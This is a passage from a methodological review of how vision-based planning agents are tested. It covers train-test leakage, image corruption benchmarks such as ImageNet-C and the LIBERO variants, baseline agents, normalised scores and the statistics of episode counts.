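None of the three tasks tests performance in a new place. The traffic-light photographs are labelled by colour but not location, so a test picture may well show a junction that also appears in training. Larger collections allow a stricter division. The training images in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset come mainly from El Camino Real, a road in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Dataset Ninja. Its test video comes from University Avenue in Palo Alto. The DriveU Traffic Light Dataset from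 Ulm University gives each physical light an identity for one drive to an intersection, and records the time and GPS position. Researchers could use these records to keep all the pictures of a junction in the same set, much as some navigation studies hold out whole buildings for testing.

None of the tasks includes a class absent from training either, though FlowerGrid easily could, because its flower collection has 77 species that the task doesn't use. If one of them appeared in a familiar cell, the classifier would have to divide its probability among 25 wrong answers. If it divided the probability evenly, the agent would have to rely on its record of its movements, while a confident wrong answer would mislead the agent about its location.

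### Near-duplicates and earlier training

Splitting driving video at random can put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. In the Bosch collection, the training images are about two seconds apart, but the 8,334 test images are consecutive frames at about 15 per second, according to Heidelberg University. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves less than a metre between two such frames. If researchers divided these frames at random between training and testing, nearly every test frame would closely resemble a training frame, and a classifier could score well by memorising the training frames. The test video also covers only about nine minutes of driving, so its thousands of labels describe far fewer separate lights.

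FrozenLake may have an even more extreme version of the problem. Gymnasium, the software library that supplies the game, normally draws a fixed map and a character facing the way it last moved. With 16 cells and four directions, the small map gives at most 64 different pictures, but Schäfers and colleagues have six times as many images. They do not describe anything else that varies between them. If nothing does, nearly every test image has an exact copy in the training set, and a good score on clean images tests the planner but gives almost no evidence of how the classifier handles new ones. Random noise would still make each corrupted copy different.

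All three classifiers started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For the traffic lights, Schäfers and colleagues kept the pretrained image-processing layers fixed and trained only a small final part, for five rounds. ImageNet has a class for traffic lights, so the network could already recognise them, although that class is not divided by colour. Some of the flower photographs also come from the web and could appear in ImageNet, and the researchers do not report checking for this. Such an overlap would rarely reveal a flower's species, because ImageNet has very few flower classes, but the network would already have seen some photographs that were meant to be new.

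This earlier training complicates the comparison with DQN, which used a small standard network with random starting weights and images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Some of DQN's disadvantage may come from the lack of pretraining rather than from learning end to end. PSRL-DQN is a fairer comparison in this respect because it learns its actions the same way but receives the pretrained classifier's probabilities instead of raw images.

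### Choosing settings on the test images

Researchers can also leak information from the test set without training on it. They might try several settings, such as learning rates or thresholds for ignoring an uncertain reading, and keep whichever gives the best test score. That score is then partly due to luck with those particular images.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 networks on five image, signal and language benchmarks to measure how much choosing settings on the test set inflates the test score. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 on MNIST-1D. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on a language task with only 2,767 examples. Test sets for planning agents can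 be even smaller, with about 154 pictures for the small FrozenLake map, so the inflation could be worse there.

The networks' ranking was more stable than their scores. Only two of 40 designs changed rank when all of them had their settings chosen on the test set, but 18 overtook a competitor when just one design at a time had this advantage. The practical danger for a study of planning agents is therefore that researchers tune their own method on the test images and run older methods with default settings. Schäfers and colleagues left most of DQN's settings at their defaults, but they published results for several uncertainty thresholds, so readers can see how much depends on the choice of threshold.

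Wrong labels cause a different kind of error. If a test picture labelled "red" actually shows a green light, the simulator will present it when the light is supposed to be red, and a car that reads it correctly will lose 100 points for driving on. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the labels of ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as a test set, and found that about 12 per cent were wrong. Test sets built from the same images, including a widely used set of corrupted images, inherit these errors. Three colours are much easier to label than 1,000 classes, so the traffic lights probably have fewer mistakes. But there are only about nine yellow test images, so a single wrong label would change the measured accuracy on yellow by about 11 percentage points.

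### Using one test set many times

When many groups compete on the same test set for years, the field as a whole may end up tuning to it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet. They divided the change in a classifier's error rate $L$ into three parts:

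$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})+(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})+(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ are the populations of images they come from. The first part measures adaptation to the old test set, the second measures the difference between the two populations, and the third measures the effect of chance in drawing the new set.

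The fall in scores was too large to be explained by chance, which accounts for only about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images. If adaptation to the old test set were the cause, later classifiers should have fallen further, because they had more opportunity to adapt. Instead, each point gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

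Much of the fall in accuracy on the new ImageNet images turned out to come from how they were matched to the old ones. The matching relied on the share of people who accepted a picture as an example of its class, which could only be estimated. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for the resulting bias. Of an average fall of 11.7 points, only about 3.6 remained unexplained. A planning agent that does worse on new images may likewise have met harder ones, so its lower score alone doesn't show that it had memorised the old images.

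*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts other reassuring evidence on reuse. In Kaggle's public machine-learning competitions, entrants' rankings on the data they could test against were a good guide to their rankings on hidden data. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which reveal little about individual test examples.

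Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores. A model can then set a record under one weighting of the scores but not another, so many more submissions reveal something about the test set. They tested this by attacking four benchmarks for language models. In one version, the attacker saw separate task scores for each submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The final model then came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 per cent of trials. This happened in 49 per cent of trials when the attacker saw only new records on a single overall score.

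These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and ordinary researchers are not trying to exploit the test set. But tests of planning agents tend to report a separate score for every task and type of corruption, which is the kind of feedback the attacks relied on. If one of these tests becomes a standard benchmark, its organisers would have good reason to keep an extra set of images unpublished.

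## How the corrupted images are made

Researchers usually make corrupted images by running a clean test set, which the agent has not seen before, through a program that blurs the pictures, fogs them or scatters noise over them. The correct labels are still known, and the damage is the only difference between the clean test and the corrupted one. The results depend heavily on what kind of damage the researchers choose, how strong they make it, how many images they damage and when the damage starts. If the agent has several cameras, the results also depend on which ones they choose to damage.

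### Fixed corruptions at five severities

The usual starting point is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three types are random noise, such as the speckle that a camera produces in low light. Four are blurs, four imitate weather or daylight, and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, making 75 corruptions. The corruptions also vary between photographs, so each one gets a different fog pattern, for example.

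Some types are harder than others, because fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the network's corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

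The network's overall score is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a later classifier, scored 76.7 per cent, which means it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, compared with 55 per cent as many on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 in how far the error rate rose with corruption.

They also asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles damage it hasn't seen before. Tests of planning agents don't always follow this rule. These tests also involve choices that don't arise with single photographs, because an agent sees a long sequence of images and the damage can appear and disappear.

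### Salt-and-pepper noise

Schäfers and colleagues use only salt-and-pepper noise. Their program picks a share of an image's pixels at random and turns each of them black or white with equal probability. They choose this share separately for each task, so that the classifier's accuracy on the noisy images is about 40 per cent.

| Task | Possible readings | Pixels replaced | Accuracy of a blind guess |
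|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 3 colours | 40% | 33% |
| FlowerGrid | 25 species | 30% | 4% |
| FrozenLake, small map | 16 positions | 30% | 6% |
| FrozenLake, large map | 64 positions | 20% | 2% |

In a second set, salt-and-pepper noise replaces the whole image. These images contain no information about the state, so the best an agent can do is ignore them. A partly noisy image may still contain a useful hint, which an agent loses if it discards the image.

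Choosing the noise by its effect on the classifier ensures that no task is trivially easy or hopeless for that classifier. However, the same noise may be milder or harsher for an agent that doesn't use the classifier. DQN, the end-to-end agent, uses 64-by-64-pixel images. Shrinking a noisy image to that size averages neighbouring pixels, which would remove much of the noise if the program had added it before shrinking the image.

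### Equal accuracy is not equal difficulty

An accuracy of 40 per cent is barely better than guessing when there are three possible answers, but ten times better than guessing when there are 25. The size of the difference can be estimated with a formula from research on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person choose among $N$ options by brain activity alone. Schäfers and colleagues do not make this calculation, so the results below are estimates and not findings from their paper. *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* gives the formula as

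$$B=\log_2 N+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

Here $P$ is the accuracy and $B$ is the information in one reading, in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The formula assumes that all classes are equally common and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

For the three colours of a traffic light, an accuracy of 0.4 gives

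$$1.585+0.4\log_2 0.4+0.6\log_2 0.3=1.585-0.529-1.042\approx 0.01$$

For the 25 flower species, it gives

$$4.644+0.4\log_2 0.4+0.6\log_2 0.025=4.644-0.529-3.193\approx 0.92$$

A noisy flower picture supplies about 65 times as much information as a noisy traffic-light picture. FlowerGrid's agent needs more information than the car does, but the flower picture still supplies about 20 per cent of what the agent would need to identify the species from scratch. The traffic-light picture supplies less than 1 per cent of what the car would need to identify the colour. The traffic-light classifier would have to be right about 88 per cent of the time to supply 0.92 bits, as the flower picture does.

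If the noisy classifier names the right traffic-light colour 40 per cent of the time and each wrong colour 30 per cent of the time, an agent that knew this should let a reading of "red" shift the odds of red against green by only 4 to 3. A reading of one flower species should shift the odds of that species against any other by 16 to 1. The agent would need about ten agreeing readings of a traffic light to shift the odds as far as one reading of a flower does, and the light would almost certainly have changed by then.

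These figures assume that errors are spread evenly, and *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* warns that the formula can give unexpected results when they are not. With equally common classes, the formula gives the lowest possible amount of information for a given accuracy. If the classifier's mistakes always turned red into green, green into yellow and yellow into red, 40 per cent accuracy would supply 0.61 bits, because each reading would rule out one colour. An agent could use this information only if it knew the pattern, and the belief update of Schäfers and colleagues has no table of the classifier's typical mistakes. It does, however, use all of the classifier's probabilities, which can contain more information than the top answer alone.

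The traffic-light colours are also far from equally common in the photographs. About 36 per cent of the collection is green, so a classifier that called every noisy picture green would score 36 per cent on a test set with the same proportions. That is close to the 40 per cent that Schäfers and colleagues aimed for, but the readings would contain no information, and reading every light as green would be the most dangerous failure at a junction. A table of how often each colour is mistaken for each other colour would show whether this was happening, which a single accuracy figure can't do.

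The choice of noise level therefore complicates comparisons between tasks. Noise reduces returns more in the junction task than in the others, which Schäfers and colleagues attribute to the classifier's overconfidence. Overconfidence probably explains much of the difference, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier would barely help the car because each noisy image contains so little information.

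### What a severity level measures

Benchmarks for robot arms set severity in two other ways. They mostly test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Because these models aren't planning agents, their scores don't carry over to planners, but the methods of corrupting images do. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulator in which an arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

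Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered LIBERO's tasks in seven ways, including the camera's position, the lighting, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction. One of the seven, which they call "sensor noise", consists of fog and four kinds of blur, and includes no random pixel noise. In their first tests, it reduced the success rates of two models, OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1 to 76.7 per cent and UniVLA from 95.2 to 25.3 per cent.

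To build the benchmark, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or nearly all of the models could solve, leaving 10,030. They sorted these into five difficulty levels by how many of four models had solved each task, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none).

These levels reflect how well the models performed, not how badly the image was corrupted. A lightly blurred image can be at level 5 if the task was already hard, and a heavily blurred one can be at level 1 if the arm could do the task without seeing much. In the runs used for the sorting, each of the four models that defined the levels must have solved everything at level 1 and nothing at level 5, so a graph of their success falling from level to level shows little about their robustness. The levels are more informative about models that weren't used in the sorting. The filtering also lowers the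 average score because it removed the tasks that most models could do.

The alternative is to fix the program's settings in advance, as in ImageNet-C. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 22 kinds of disturbance at three severities each, and tests seven models over 93,800 episodes. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed episodes and, on average, 39.7 to 62.7 per cent of disturbed ones. Only ten of the disturbances affect vision. The others include misspelt instructions and delayed movements, so the overall score isn't a measure of visual robustness. On the ten visual disturbances, success ranged from 31.2 to 60.9 per cent.

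The same corruption settings can affect two models very differently. Chen and colleagues applied motion blur with widths of 5, 9 and 15 pixels. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 65.0 to 34.5 to 0.5 per cent, while that of TBD-VLA stayed between 64.5 and 66.5 per cent.

Sometimes a model did better when the severity rose. As shadows deepened, TBD-VLA's success went from 65.0 to 71.5 per cent and then back to 66.5. Each of these figures comes from 200 episodes, so a difference of 6.5 points could easily be chance. When Chen and colleagues put one, three and then five irrelevant objects in the scene, π0.5's success rose from 75.5 to 82.0 to 93.0 per cent, which is too large a rise to be chance. They suggest that small reversals could come from chance, from quirks of particular tasks, or from a disturbance that accidentally helps the arm, but they don't explain this large one.

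The results at their mildest settings are also puzzling. Most people would hardly notice JPEG compression at quality 90, yet success fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent for π0.5 and from 95.5 to 64.5 per cent for TBD-VLA. It seems unlikely that light compression harms π0.5 far more than five extra objects do. Some of the fall may have come from another difference between the clean and disturbed episodes, perhaps in how the software ran them. Running the damage program with its strength set to zero would help check this, because any fall in success that remained could not be due to image damage.

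### Noise that the planner expects

Schäfers and colleagues use a noise probability to set the share of noisy images. At a probability of 0.3, they replace 30 per cent of the planning images and 30 per cent of the test images with noisy versions. The planner therefore learns how often noise will occur.

The probability of noise changes the value of waiting. Suppose three quarters of the images are pure noise and the classifier recognises them as useless. A car that waits for a clean image of the light will need four looks on average. A planner that expected only clean images would plan for one look, and might send the car to a junction where it has to wait for several steps. A planner with the right noise probability can allow for the delay in advance.

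Schäfers and colleagues trained the classifier on clean images. They cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured some of the flower pictures, but they do not list salt-and-pepper noise among these changes. So although the agent has accurate expectations about how often noise will appear, its classifier has not been trained on noisy images.

DQN's training set includes the planning images, so if those are noisy, its network learns directly from noisy images. PSRL-DQN learns its actions from the classifier's output on noisy images, and can learn that some of those outputs are unreliable. This gives both agents an advantage in the test over the belief-based agents, whose update treats the classifier's probabilities as correct.

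Whether agents should be trained on the corruptions beforehand depends on the purpose of the test. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it assumes "zero prior knowledge" of a corruption even when a model encounters it many times. For example, a delivery robot in a foggy town could be trained on images of fog. Fei and colleagues did something similar, training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered examples, including blurred and foggy images with different settings from those in the test. Success under "sensor noise" rose from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent. The training also included several other kinds of alteration, so the blurred and foggy images may not account for the whole improvement.

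Schäfers and colleagues' test is harder than this because the classifier has not been trained on corrupted images, but easier than ImageNet-C because the policy is computed with the same noise level used in the test. It suits a robot whose operators know roughly how often its camera fails. One could test the effect of unexpected noise, such as from a storm, by computing the policy with 10 per cent noise and testing it with 50 per cent.

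### Fresh noise and lasting damage

In the experiments of Schäfers and colleagues, the simulator picks a new image at every step, so whether one image is noisy does not affect whether the next one is. At a noise probability of 0.5, the chance of five noisy images in a row is only about 3 per cent. An agent that can wait will nearly always see a clean image within a few steps.

Suppose instead that the camera has a dirty lens on half of its trips. Half of all images are still damaged, but on trips with a dirty lens the car never gets a clean image, however long it waits. A planner that used only the average share of damaged images would overestimate the benefit of waiting. To plan properly, it would need to include the condition of the lens in its list of states, so that a run of poor images could raise its estimate of the chance of more.

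Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, with sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes gradually, for example by tilting, brightening or moving. It measures how often the classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next. This helps identify erratic classifiers, but a classifier that labels a red light green in every frame gets a perfect stability score. Such a consistent error is worse than an erratic one for an agent that accumulates evidence.

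Most robot-arm benchmarks change the conditions before the robot starts, as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) points out. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) instead change them while the robot is working, in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*. In their main experiment, blur or fog appears at a random point between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through an episode and stays until the end. They also varied the timing and tested SALT, a method that lets the model keep learning after the corruption appears. The table gives success rates for SmolVLA, a small model, averaged over four kinds of blur and fog.

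| When the images are damaged | Unchanged model | With SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| From the first image | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| From 10% of the way through | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| From 25% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| From 50% | 45.1% | 57.0% |
| From 75% | 53.9% | 62.5% |
| From a random point (30–70%) to the end | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| From a random point, but only briefly | 57.2% | 64.9% |
| Growing gradually from the start | 37.6% | 46.0% |

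Later damage does less harm to the unchanged model, as expected, since the arm has already done part of the task. In the second column, SALT improves success by 16.5 points when the damage starts 10 per cent of the way through, but by only 0.4 points when it starts with the first image, although the unchanged model does about equally badly in both cases.

SALT corrects a model using movements it predicted before the image was corrupted. From each image, SmolVLA predicts its next 50 movements and carries out eight of them before taking a new image, which leaves 42 unused. If the new image is suddenly blurred, the unused movements still come from a clear view, so SALT trains the model to produce similar movements from the blurred image. It repeats this with later images, each time using the unused movements from the corrected model. If the images are blurred from the beginning, SALT has no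 clear view to learn from. A study therefore has to test corruption that starts mid-episode as well as corruption present from the first image, to show both that SALT can work and where its main weakness lies.

When the camera fails should also matter for a planner that keeps a belief. If the agent has already formed an accurate belief, it can act from memory for a while, as long as the world doesn't change too fast. If the camera fails before the first look, the agent has nothing to remember. The salt-and-pepper tests do not separate these cases, because the noise is equally likely at every step.

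Lee and colleagues also ran a larger model, GR00T N1.7, in their main experiment, and SALT raised its average success from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent. The same corruptions affected the two models differently. Fog reduced SmolVLA's success from 71.5 to 46.0 per cent, but GR00T N1.7's only from 81.5 to 78.0. Blur like that seen through textured glass was the second mildest corruption for SmolVLA and the worst for GR00T N1.7. A test with only one type of corruption could therefore have put one model well ahead and been wrong about their order under another type.

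### Which camera, and which moment

Many robot arms have one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist. *LIBERO-Plus* corrupts only the images from the first. Lee and colleagues corrupt the images from both, reasoning that a change in lighting affects every camera. SmolVLA succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time when only the overlooking view was corrupted and 43.9 per cent when both views were.

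Fei and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing camera images with plain black ones. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, but when the wrist camera was left intact, three models still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time. An agent that scores well with one corrupted camera may therefore only be relying on another. For a planner that combines several sensors, the choice of which cameras to corrupt also affects whether the sensors' errors are independent, as the belief update assumes.

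Lee and colleagues also corrupted the camera images of a real robot. They either applied the same blur and fog programs or changed the scene physically, by switching off the lights or hanging a mesh in front of the overhead camera. The effect of the physical changes varied a lot between tasks. In a task with two toy cats and two cups, the unchanged model succeeded in 16 of 20 trials under normal conditions but in only 1 of 20 with the lights off. In another task, where the robot put a block in a drawer and closed it, the model succeeded in 10 of 20 trials under normal conditions and 9 of 20 in the dark. These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 trials, but the difference between the tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

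An image can also mislead an agent even when it has no visible damage. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a robot-arm benchmark with 96 settings, includes cameras that deliver old images and cameras that disagree with each other. At the junction, a delayed photograph of a green light would be sharp, and the classifier could read it correctly with high confidence. But the light stays green with probability 0.6 at each step, so a green image one step old would be wrong about the present 40 per cent of the time. Measures of the classifier's uncertainty wouldn't reveal the problem.

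## Reference agents, scores and sample sizes

On clean test images, the main agent of Schäfers and colleagues has an average return of −3.57 at the junction and 0.31 on the large FrozenLake map. To judge from these scores how well the agent uses its camera, one has to compare them with the same planner's scores with perfect vision and with no vision. A car with perfect vision would also lose points at the junction by waiting for the light to change, and an agent that never looked at its images might still cross the ice fairly often.

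### Perfect vision and no vision

Schäfers and colleagues test an oracle agent and a no-vision agent. The simulator gives the oracle agent the part of the state that the images would reveal, such as the colour of the light. The no-vision agent updates its belief from everything except the images. Both use the same planner as the main agent, HSVI, which computes a policy in advance by narrowing the upper and lower bounds on the expected return from each belief. The difference between the two agents' scores therefore measures how much the information in the images helps in that task.

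The oracle can still do badly, because at the junction it depends on an audio sensor that gives false alarms, and on FrozenLake it can slip. The no-vision agent still has a lot of information, which always includes the car's exact position at the junction and whether the ice on FrozenLake is currently slippery. On FrozenLake it can therefore track its position by counting moves until it slips.

Agents can navigate well without vision. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. These agents succeeded in 95.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 94.0 per cent for an earlier agent with a depth camera. Without the blind agents' score, readers might credit the sighted agent's success to its camera.

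*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark where a high score is supposed to require understanding a written instruction. The researchers trained a small model that can't process text and looks up each task by its number. On three of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, the same kind of model scored 18.8 per cent, compared with a best score of 79.2 per cent, so a high score there is better evidence of ability.

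### The learning agents

DQN, the end-to-end network, receives several recent images stacked together, which gives it a short memory. The other two baselines adapt a method called PSRL, from Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. In the original method, one network predicts the state from what the agent observes, and a second chooses an action from that prediction. The two train together on a combined loss:

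$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{S}$$

The first term measures how well the agent acts, the second measures how well it predicts the state, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Because the second network is trained on predicted states rather than true ones, it can learn to compensate for the first network's mistakes.

Schäfers and colleagues train the classifier beforehand, and both of their PSRL agents use only its current output. PSRL-DQN learns by trial and error which action to take given the classifier's probabilities, while PSRL-HSVI uses those probabilities as its belief and selects actions with HSVI. Lanier and colleagues found that training the state predictor beforehand tended to work worse than training both parts together, so PSRL-DQN's results may understate how well their method can perform.

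PSRL-HSVI is the most informative comparison because it has the same classifier and planner as the main agent and differs only in how it forms its belief. That difference involves more than remembering old images, because the main agent's update also uses the transition probabilities, which rule out, for example, crossing the whole grid in one step.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows that a gap of this kind is easy to misread. In a small grid world, an agent with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points. But a memoryless agent of the same size that also received the current time step succeeded on 91.7 per cent of episodes on new maps, against 95.0 per cent for the agent with memory. Episodes had a time limit and the reward shrank with time, so the agent with memory had mostly been using it to keep track of time.

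### Results on clean images

The returns are easier to compare on a scale where the no-vision agent scores 0 and the oracle scores 1:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{V_{\text{agent}}-V_{\text{no vision}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{no vision}}}$$

Here $V$ is the average return. Schäfers and colleagues publish only the returns, so the normalised scores below are calculated from their figures. PBP-HSVI is their main agent, named after their method, perception-based beliefs. The weighted version gives a reading less weight when the classifier seems uncertain, and the threshold version discards uncertain readings.

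| Agent | Intersection | Normalised | FlowerGrid | Normalised | FrozenLake, small | FrozenLake, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −3.32 | 1.00 | 57.8 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| PBP-HSVI | −3.57 | 0.98 | 56.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| PBP-HSVI, weighted | −4.11 | 0.93 | 56.5 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| PBP-HSVI, threshold | −4.47 | 0.90 | 52.3 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| PSRL-HSVI | −3.41 | 0.99 | 45.1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
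| PSRL-DQN | −4.03 | 0.94 | 40.1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| DQN | −6.35 | 0.75 | 34.5 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| PBP-POMCP, threshold | −15.7 | −0.02 | 30.8 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| No vision | −15.4 | 0 | 24.3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

FlowerGrid separates the agents best. DQN's return is about 60 per cent of the oracle's and the no-vision agent's is 42 per cent, so DQN gets only 30 per cent of the benefit that the images could provide. PBP-HSVI gets 96 per cent. This task has the least accurate classifier. When the classifier mistakes a flower for a species on the far side of the grid, PSRL-HSVI treats the prediction as correct, while PBP-HSVI can largely discount it because it would require an impossible move.

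At the junction, PSRL-HSVI does slightly better than PBP-HSVI, scoring −3.41 against −3.57. The gap is small enough that Schäfers and colleagues can fairly describe PBP-HSVI as on par with or better than every other algorithm on all the tasks. One clear picture of a traffic light shows its colour, so earlier pictures add little information.

The table contradicts the text more directly on POMCP, the planner that works with guessed states. According to the text, the POMCP agent outperforms the no-vision agent in every environment, but in the table its return at the junction is −15.7, lower than the no-vision agent's −15.4. Schäfers and colleagues attribute the POMCP agent's poor results to a slow implementation. They also found that its guessed states closely matched the true belief on mostly clean images, which suggests that the poor results come from the search for actions rather than from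 perception.

FrozenLake is a weak test of vision. On the large map, the oracle scores only 0.08 more than the no-vision agent, and returns are published to two decimal places, so the smallest visible difference is an eighth of that range. The goal on the standard map is at least 14 moves away, so discounting keeps the return of any episode below about 0.51. Even with that limit, an average over 1,000 episodes could be off by up to 0.016 by chance, or a fifth of the range. Five agents tie with the oracle at 0.31, but they could still differ noticeably in how well they use the images.

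DQN scores 0.01 on the large map, which would be −2.75 on the normalised scale. Bad vision alone can't explain this, because an agent that ignored its images could get 0.23. But the no-vision agent is given the map and the transition probabilities, while DQN has to learn everything from a reward that it receives only on reaching the goal. If it rarely reached the goal while exploring, it had almost nothing to learn from. PSRL-DQN also had 300,000 practice steps and scored 0.31, so the classifier's readings apparently made the task learnable.

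### Scores that disagree

A return combines how often an agent succeeds with how long it takes, and the rewards set the trade-off between the two. Suppose one car waits three steps on average and crosses on red once in 100 trips, while another waits ten steps and never crosses on red. Ignoring ambulances, their returns are about −3.6 and −8.0, so the first car has the higher return even though the second has the higher success rate.

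A return also may not show how an agent fails. An agent that scores 0.31 on the large FrozenLake map might reach the goal every time in about 24 moves, or it might take the shortest route and fall into a hole on 40 per cent of its attempts. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend publishing several measures and a description of the failures, which would distinguish such cases.

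Navigation studies usually give the success rate and a path-weighted success rate, called SPL:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

For episode $i$, $S_i$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's route. An agent that reaches the goal by a route twice as long as the shortest one scores 0.5.

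Success rate and SPL can rank agents in opposite orders. Wijmans and colleagues compared their blind agent with a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets, with an oracle telling it whether to turn left or right. The program always reached the goal, and the blind agent reached it 95.1 per cent of the time. But the blind agent had the higher SPL, 62.9 against 46.0. An agent with an oracle's help may therefore not score best on every measure, especially if it plans badly. The agent with a depth camera had nearly the same success rate as the blind agent but an SPL of 83.0, so its camera (or its larger training set) helped it find shorter routes.

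Relative drop measures how much of its clean performance an agent loses when its images are damaged. In *NavTrust*, Jiang and colleagues use the complementary figure, the share that it keeps. For $K$ corruptions it is

$$\text{retention}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0}$$

where $m_0$ is the agent's score on clean images and $m_k$ its score under corruption $k$. This can make a poor agent look robust. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an agent that had gone on learning in the test apartments, which had damaged its navigation. It succeeded in 37.3 per cent of episodes with a clean camera and 57.9 per cent with a cracked lens, a retention of 155 per cent. The ordinary agent fell from 98.8 to 82.1 per cent, a retention of 83 per cent. Anyone choosing by relative drop would pick the agent that fails more than twice as often with the cracked lens.

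Retention also makes no sense for negative returns. If a car's return fell from −3.57 to −7.14, the formula would give a retention of 200 per cent. The normalised score avoids this. Its scale also stays the same when images are corrupted, because neither reference agent uses them.

### How many episodes are enough

If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent episodes, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is

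$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50 per cent, the interval is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 episodes, about 14 with 50 and about 3 with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many episodes. Because small samples give such wide intervals, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, recommends running at least 100 episodes of a task before drawing conclusions about it.

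Comparing two agents takes more trials than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a test needs about 356 trials of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests of robot arms often use between 10 and 60 trials.

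Schäfers and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for every agent except POMCP. That is enough for FlowerGrid, where the gaps are large, but agents are harder to compare at the junction because rare disasters dominate the average. If crossing on red loses an agent about 80 points after discounting, two extra red-light crossings in 1,000 episodes would account for the whole 0.16-point gap between PSRL-HSVI and PBP-HSVI. If each agent ran about three red lights in 1,000 episodes, chance in those crossings alone would give each average an interval of about 0.27 points either way. That is larger than the gap, so the scores don't show which of the two agents is better.

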